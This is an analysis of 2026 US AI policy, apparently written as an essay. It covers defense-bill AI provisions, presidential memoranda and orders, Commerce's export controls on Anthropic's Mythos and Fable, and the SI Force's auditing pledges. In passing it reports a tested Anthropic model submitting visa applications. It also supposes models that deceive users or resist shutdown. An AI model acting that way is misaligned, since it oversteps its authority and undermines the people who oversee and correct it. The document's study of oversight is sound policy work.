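The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) makes a similar argument against a Senate provision restricting contractors' stock buybacks and dividends, warning that it could drive companies out of the defense market. The Chamber represents many contractors, so it has an interest in making this argument. But safety rules that applied only to contractors would have the same weakness, since a careless developer could avoid them by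 selling elsewhere.

For procurement to produce safeguards, the buyer also has to want them. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its purchasing power to demand fewer limits on its use of a model. Congress has been cautious as well. According to Toh, the fiscal 2026 act bars intelligence agencies from treating its AI standards as authority to make suppliers alter a model to favor a viewpoint. He doubts that this provision would stop an agency from requiring tests for bias, but a cautious official might read it more broadly.

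Other parts of the act reduce what suppliers have to disclose. Under the act, companies must certify their cost data only for contracts above $10 million, up from $2 million, and "nontraditional" contractors, which include many technology firms, are exempt. Toh calls these changes disastrous because the military depends on so few AI suppliers. The changes concern prices rather than safety, but they show Congress trying to attract technology companies by requiring less of them.

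Contracts are therefore a promising way to improve security, which the Pentagon wants anyway, but a poor way to limit how fast companies develop dangerous models. Even the Banks-Gillibrand reporting bill would apply only to developers whose models the Pentagon buys.

### Why did Congress choose these risks?

Committee jurisdiction explains part of the pattern, because the Armed Services Committees control rules for the Pentagon but not for private developers. Other measures can still get into the defense bill if the chair of the responsible committee supports them. The investment limits fell under the Senate Banking Committee, and its chair, Scott, wanted them. The committee's *Chairman Scott Celebrates Key Banking Committee National Security Wins* (2025) lists them among his successes in the final fiscal 2026 text. The chip bills also needed his approval in 2026. A testing requirement for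 developers would need similar support from Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee.

The argument about competition with China helps provisions that keep Chinese AI out of the Pentagon and American chips out of China, but it hurts domestic safety rules, whose opponents use it too. The Foundation for American Innovation, which attacked compulsory testing by the Energy Department, joined two other conservative groups in demanding that House leaders include the chip bills, according to Semafor. These positions are consistent if the goal is to stay ahead of China. Advocates worried about loss of control have a harder argument to make, because they have to show that staying ahead is not enough.

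A measure's chances also depend on whom it hurts. DeepSeek had no important American ally to argue for it, and a ban barely affected the Pentagon. The GAIN AI Act, by contrast, threatened the sales of one of the world's most valuable companies. Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) reported that Microsoft and Americans for Responsible Innovation supported the act, while Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed it. The White House wanted to sell American chips around the world and sided with Nvidia, and the provision failed even though it was aimed at China.

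A year later, similar opposition was less effective. Semafor reported that the White House opposed the chip bills, as did much of the technology industry. But senators of both parties were angry about chip smuggling. At the hearing on December 3, Scott said that "our national security was jeopardized", and Warren accused the government of letting Nvidia put profits first (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Faisal reports that Huang acknowledged the smuggling. Banks complained at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and now said it supported the bill.

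This is mildly encouraging for supporters of rules on AI developers, because it shows that leaders of both parties can agree to restrict a powerful American company after something goes visibly wrong. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was similar in some ways, but it did not give Republicans and Democrats a common foreign opponent, and the committee chairs did not unite behind one response. Congress may not reach that kind of agreement on loss of control without a more serious incident, or a clearer explanation of why the next one could be worse.

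### What did the interest groups want?

Americans for Responsible Innovation has claimed some credit for the fiscal 2026 act. The group says it lobbied directly for section 1513, helped section 1533 survive the final negotiation and helped shape both chambers' versions of what became section 1535. It also celebrated section 6602 and section 347, on logistics. It likes the logistics provision because tracking supplies is a fairly low-risk use of AI that leaves people in control of military decisions. Of the group's five "wins", two mainly promote AI adoption and only one is about AGI.

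The group used the defense bill sensibly, asking for things that the Armed Services Committees could grant and that few members would oppose. Its larger requests in 2026, for binding standards and independent audits of private developers, had not become law by early December.

The America First Policy Institute, which former Trump administration officials founded, praised many of the same provisions for different reasons. Its December 2025 fact sheet lists the assessment of Pentagon models under "Human Dignity and Trust" and the DeepSeek ban under "American Security". It puts the AGI committee under "Government Efficiency and Readiness", next to AI for logistics and training. Americans for Responsible Innovation presents the same committee as a way to plan for AI risks before they arise. The text fits both descriptions, which probably helped the provision pass but also leaves the committee's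 members free to choose which purpose to focus on.

Basumallik and colleagues at the Institute for Law & AI focus more on whether the Pentagon will carry out the provisions. They give particular attention to five sections, three of which (1513, 1533 and 1535) are also on Americans for Responsible Innovation's list, and suggest ways for Congress to follow up. Section 1061, for example, requires the Pentagon to state how long it expects a waiver of its autonomous weapons policy to last. They would also require it to tell Congress when a waiver lasts longer than expected, because an "urgent" exception could otherwise continue for years with little scrutiny. If Congress writes detailed weapons rules into law, they suggest it consider having the rules expire after one or two years so that members have to review them.

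In a letter to the fiscal 2026 negotiators, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) asked for changes on purchasing, intellectual property, cybersecurity, housing and firefighting foam, but made no request about AI. It then backed the final bill and praised its purchasing reforms in the *Key Vote Letter on the NDAA* (2025). The AI provisions evidently did not worry the Chamber enough to make it oppose the bill.

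By October 2026 the Chamber had taken a position on at least one AI infrastructure project, a House proposal for the Pentagon to test commercial data centers in orbit. It also asked Congress to extend the 2015 law on sharing information about cyberattacks until 2035. Supporters of the AI antitrust exemption cite that law as a precedent. In the same letter, the Chamber objected to provisions on buybacks and on the government's rights to contractors' technical data. The objection about technical data also matters for AI, because an agency that wants to inspect or replace a supplier's model may need some of the rights the Chamber wants companies to keep.

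## Did statutes last better than executive orders?

After Trump cancelled Biden's order, supporters of AI safety rules turned to Congress because no president can cancel a statute alone. But a statute, though harder to repeal, can still expire on a date written into it, lack the staff and money to work, or be ignored by officials. The table uses these four tests to compare Biden's order, the two sections of the fiscal 2026 act that matter most for advanced AI, and the order on government access to new models that Trump signed on June 2, 2026.

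| | Executive Order 14110 | Section 1535 (AGI committee) | Section 1533 (model assessments) | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can repeal it? | The president alone | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers | The president alone |
| When does it expire? | No date, but Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025 | December 31, 2027 | The team ends on December 31, 2030, and another office takes over | No date |
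| Does it have staff and money? | Only what agencies already had | None of its own | A team of existing officials | Only what agencies already have |
| Do officials carry it out? | Largely, though the rule for regular company reports was never final | No public sign of the committee by June 30, 2026 | Too early to judge, since assessments can run until January 1, 2028 | Reportedly on time, but in secret |

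The statutes clearly did better than the executive orders only in avoiding repeal. Biden's order has the best record of being carried out. His White House reported that agencies completed more than 100 of the order's tasks in the first year.

### Counting the days

Biden signed the order on October 30, 2023, according to the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), and it lasted 448 days. The committee in section 1535 will end 743 days after the fiscal 2026 act became law, unless Congress changes the date. That is almost ten months longer than the order lasted, but the Pentagon had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee, so it might exist for only 639 days.

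Biden's order was short-lived mainly because he signed it with less than 15 months left in his term. Trump signed his June 2026 order much earlier in his term. If he keeps it and his successor revokes it on January 20, 2029, it will have lasted 963 days, 220 more than the statute allows for the steering committee. An order from a president with years left in office can therefore outlast a law with an early sunset. Section 1533's team can last longer than either, continuing for 1,839 days and well into the next president's term.

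The best evidence that a statute protects a policy comes from the rules on AI in the intelligence agencies. Trump left Biden's 2024 national security memorandum on AI in place for the first 16 months of his second term, then rescinded it and its attached guidance on June 5, 2026. He could not withdraw Sections 6602 and 6603 of the fiscal 2026 act, which stayed in force. They require the agencies to track how well their AI performs and to set testing standards, though Toh had found both sections thin compared with Biden's guidance.

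### Did the Pentagon meet its first deadlines?

The fiscal 2026 act's first deadlines for the Pentagon's work on AI were April 1 for the steering committee and the sandbox task force, June 1 for the model assessment team, June 16 for the security update and August 1 for the sandbox briefing.

People outside the government can't easily tell which of these deadlines the Pentagon met, because the act doesn't require it to announce publicly when it meets one. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material by June 30 showing whether the steering committee existed or had met, though they did not think this was necessarily a reason to worry. In their July commentary, they list the other deadlines but don't say whether the Pentagon met them. This evidence doesn't show whether the April and June deadlines were met or missed.

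The statute is weaker because outsiders can't confirm that the committee exists. A committee can do useful work in private, but without that confirmation, outside experts can't offer it advice and reporters can't ask why it hasn't met. Requiring the committee to post its membership and meeting dates online would have cost almost nothing.

### Senator Banks's letters

Banks, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth about the steering committee on March 3, four weeks before it was due to exist. The letter, which the Office of Senator Jim Banks published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), is more than a reminder of the deadline. It suggests six subjects for the committee:

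- how far Chinese developers are behind American ones, and how accurately the Pentagon can measure the gap;
- what Chinese scientists and officials believe about the opportunities and risks of AGI;
- whether AI could become good enough at AI research to give one country a lasting lead;
- how Chinese developers' security practices compare with American ones;
- how China might sabotage or poison American AI development;
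- whether the United States could detect advanced AI that China was building or running in secret data centers.

Banks's questions are good, and several are specific enough that an evasive answer would be obvious. For example, he asks which signs of a hidden data center the Pentagon would need to track, such as power use, cooling and chip deliveries. His question about AI research concerns the same self-improvement that the SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit, but he treats it mostly as something China might achieve first. His six subjects don't include whether the Pentagon could keep control of an American system.

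The staff briefing Banks requested would have been due by May 2. On May 14 he sent another letter, this time to the secretaries of the Treasury, Commerce and State and two White House officials. He praised their handling of security threats from advanced AI, including Anthropic's Mythos model, according to a release from his office. Banks (2026), in *AI Next Steps Letter*, also asked which AI policies would be worth discussing with China even if it was certain to cheat, and how Congress could help the administration. He requested another briefing within 60 days.

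A senator's letter can't compel an answer, though it gives an official who wants more staff for the steering committee something to point to.

An amendment to the fiscal 2027 defense bill, filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026), proposed an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study what AGI would mean for national security and competition with China. That study would overlap heavily with the steering committee's work. Extending that committee and giving it a staff would probably achieve more than having another part of the Pentagon start again.

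### What can Congress do about a missed deadline?

Like most of Congress's reporting requirements, Section 1535 has no penalty for a late report. When a report is late, members usually begin with letters, hearings and requests for briefings, the methods that Basumallik and colleagues recommend. These work best when the official expects to need something from the congressional committee later. The deputy secretary of defense, who co-chairs the steering committee, needs the Armed Services Committees' support for almost everything in the Pentagon's yearly request.

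If this fails, Congress can hold back money. The fiscal 2026 act withheld a quarter of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon gave the defense committees unedited video of its attacks on suspected drug boats. A similar clause in the fiscal 2028 act could hold back part of an office's budget until the AGI report arrived. This method is strong but slow. If the Pentagon missed the January 31, 2027 deadline, the clause might not become law until December 2027, when the steering committee would have only days left.

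Individual senators can act sooner by delaying the Pentagon's nominees. A congressional committee can subpoena documents, although a fight over a subpoena can last years. Congress can also ask the Government Accountability Office to investigate, which would at least establish whether the steering committee had met. A lawsuit is unlikely to help, because courts rarely let members of Congress sue over a report they didn't receive.

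All of these methods depend on someone in Congress wanting the report. Democrats will chair the committees when it comes due, and they will have more reason than Republicans to embarrass Trump's Pentagon over a missed deadline. They may be less interested in an incomplete report that arrives on time, which is the more likely problem. Basumallik and colleagues also urge Congress to keep up the pressure during the steering committee's last 11 months. Congress could hold a hearing in the spring of 2027 to ask the Pentagon for a list of decisions it has made because of the report, and another in the autumn to check whether it has carried them out.

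### How can a president work around a statute?

A president can weaken a law without breaking it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the June 5 document that replaced Biden's memorandum, orders agencies to follow existing law and doesn't openly contradict the fiscal 2026 act, but it could still make several of the act's sections much less effective. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption.

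One method is to act before the statute's requirements take effect. The memorandum set a deadline of October 3, 2026 for faster procurement, eight months before the assessment framework under section 1533 is due. By the time the framework is ready, thousands of people may rely on the new models every day, and an official who finds a problem with one will have to argue for withdrawing it.

The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by October 3. These might help the section 1533 team, which could start from them instead of inventing its own. But the Pentagon could also comply with the law without extra work by presenting tests designed for fast procurement as the framework that Congress ordered. Basumallik and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone will coordinate the two efforts. Congress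 could find out by asking the team which of its tests would be stricter than the memorandum's.

A president can also change the policy that a statute refers to. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and ordered a review every year after that. Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives that directive. If the new version let one official approve a drone that previously needed approval from three, the Pentagon could field the drone quickly without a waiver. Section 1061 would still be in force, but it would not require the Pentagon to notify Congress in this case.

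The fiscal 2024 act's 30-day notice rule provides some protection. If the Pentagon met the September 3 deadline, it had to explain the changes to the defense committees by October 3. The House's fiscal 2027 defense bill would require an update within a year of becoming law, probably more than a year after the president's deadline. The bill's main use would be to set minimum contents for the directive. Basumallik and colleagues note that these include a way to identify the commander responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending each use of force.

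### Contracts as a threat

The memorandum deals with suppliers more forcefully. It tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that repeatedly violate its policies. The law firm Crowell interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026). An agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year, but must report them to two White House advisers rather than to Congress.

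The threat gives suppliers another reason to hide their models' weaknesses, which would make the documentation and tests under section 1533 less useful. An official could reasonably distinguish an honest warning from an attempt to control military policy, but a supplier would have to trust the official to do so.

The memorandum also says that no company should be able to disable a system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon has a good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise shut down a targeting system in the middle of a war. But a developer that discovers one of its models has been deceiving users can withdraw it from commercial customers the same day. It might need the Pentagon's permission to withdraw the model from military networks, where users might not want to give it up. The contracts should include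 a fast procedure for this case, but the memorandum doesn't call for one.

In other respects the memorandum has stronger requirements on loss of control than the fiscal 2026 act. It requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. Section 1535 of the act only requires the steering committee to assess whether people could override advanced AI. The memorandum also directs agencies to prioritize research on control, if Congress provides the money. Like Biden's memorandum, however, it creates no rights enforceable in court, and the next president can easily rescind it.

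### The executive moved faster

In 2026 the administration did more to restrict frontier models in a few weeks than Congress had done in years. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models on June 12, S. 2938 had been in a Senate committee for 256 days. This is a serious argument against relying on Congress, especially because the administration had come into office promising fewer rules.

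Trump's June 2 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can carry out or assist cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the government would help select. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model wouldn't count as covered just because it could help someone make a pathogen or resisted being shut down.

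The order cites no statute. It relies on the president's general authority over federal agencies, which lets him make them set up a program but not make a private company join it. An article in Just Security argues that Trump could not have lawfully required licenses without authority from an existing law or a new one. The order disclaims mandatory licensing. In this respect it was weaker than Biden's order, which used the Defense Production Act to require disclosure.

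The order was also easy to change before it was signed. According to the lobbying firm BGR, in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Trump was due to sign a more ambitious version on May 21 but rejected it a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. One adviser apparently stopped that version in an afternoon, whereas stopping a bill in Congress can take dozens of people, although a single committee chair can sometimes do it. Trump signed a smaller order 12 days later.

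The agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, around the August 1 deadline, but the administration declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. OpenAI's experience supports this view. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on June 26 the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of government-vetted organizations. This was five weeks before the framework was due, and the order gave officials no power to require a restricted release.

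Secrecy makes such a system hard to judge. A developer can't plan for a threshold it hasn't seen, and the public can't tell whether the government is blocking dangerous models or favoring certain companies. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists proposal for strengthening the order, argues that people should not have to accept AI's most important outputs on faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify. The classified tests need some protection because publishing them could help attackers, but the procedure, the deadlines and the names of the officials who decide don't need to be secret.

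### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The June 12 action was much more forceful. Commerce Secretary Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a license for exports that didn't require one before. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and applied to any foreign person anywhere, including the company's foreign employees. The law firm called this use of export controls unprecedented. Anthropic disabled both models the same day, presumably because it couldn't check the nationality of every user.

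The government did not publish the letter at the time, as Just Security noted in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law didn't require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

The restrictions ended almost as simply. In late June, Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos again, after Anthropic promised to work with the government on standards and future releases. Axios, in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), called the arrangement part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. All the restrictions ended on June 30, 18 days after they began, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Lutnick announced on social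 media that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

The action was fast because it rested on a statute. A June 18 letter to Lutnick from the Office of Representative Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), identifies the statute as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Congress passed it as part of the fiscal 2019 defense authorization act, which also restricted Huawei equipment in section 889. The most forceful step any American official took against a frontier model in 2026 therefore depended on a 2018 defense bill. The Export Control Reform Act has no sunset, and it exempts most export decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court.

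It is still uncertain whether export control law covers the use of a model. Export controls cover transfers of technology, such as sending a chip design to a foreign company. When someone in Paris asks Fable a question, they receive an answer, not the model's weights. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the letter as stretching the law to cover mere use. The government withdrew the letter so quickly that no court had to decide the question. Another company could receive a similar letter, and its lawyers would know little more about whether it was legal than Anthropic's did.

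Easy reversal helps when officials restrict a model by mistake, because customers are better off with a restriction that lasts 18 days than with one that only Congress can lift. But the same flexibility makes it hard to distinguish a safety decision from a political one. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Pentagon since the winter. The government may have had good evidence that Anthropic's models were dangerous, but it published no reasons, so outsiders couldn't rule out that the dispute had influenced the decision. The FRONTIER Act would make this suspicion easier to test by requiring a finding of imminent catastrophic risk before officials could restrict a model.

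Members of Congress mostly responded by asking questions. By August, according to the summary of *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026), some were calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc", while the White House and the companies worked on secret safety measures. Congress could have narrowed or clarified the 2018 law, but that would have required a bill, and the AI bills were already stuck.

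### The SI Force and the auditors

The administration's response to the summer's incidents became more organized in the autumn. After AI executives signed the accord at the White House on September 29, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", or SI Force, on October 4, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The force first acted after an incident in which, a State Department spokesman told Gold (2026), an Anthropic model being tested submitted visa applications (*Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

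Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the SI Force adopted its charter on October 15 and had 120 days to advise on how the government should handle rapid AI development. Counted from that date, the period ends on February 12, 2027. The group commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk, including "model control and accountability". That topic is closer to safety advocates' concerns than almost anything in the fiscal 2026 act.

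On December 3 the SI Force agreed on deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By December 31 each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and receive the first report in 2028 without breaking any of its pledges.

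Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the underlying accord "nonbinding". The accord's only legal basis is the companies' consent, so a company can withdraw without going to court and the White House can abandon it without repealing anything. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the SI Force's vice chairs, might be able to treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice. But a company could probably avoid this by announcing a change of policy.

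The companies have other reasons to cooperate. They saw Commerce take two models offline with a letter, and several want Pentagon contracts that officials can end under the June 5 memorandum. These threats may be enough to get auditors hired within four weeks, while the FRONTIER Act's July text would have given companies a year before their first audits were due. Executive action also doesn't need 60 votes in the Senate, and the SI Force can add requirements as it learns what works.

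The threats also depend on the people making them. A president who wanted a quick victory over China, or who needed the companies' support, could stop asking about audits without having to explain why. A statute with the same four-week deadline would let a new administration or a judge enforce the duty later, even if the current administration neglected it.

The Pentagon's AGI report and the companies' internal standards are both due on January 31, 2027, which will allow a direct comparison. The Pentagon is legally required to deliver the report and publish the unclassified part, so outsiders will be able to see whether it arrived and how carefully it covers control of advanced AI. The companies have only promised to have their standards in place. Unless they also publish them, the public will have to rely on the companies and the White House to learn whether they kept that promise.
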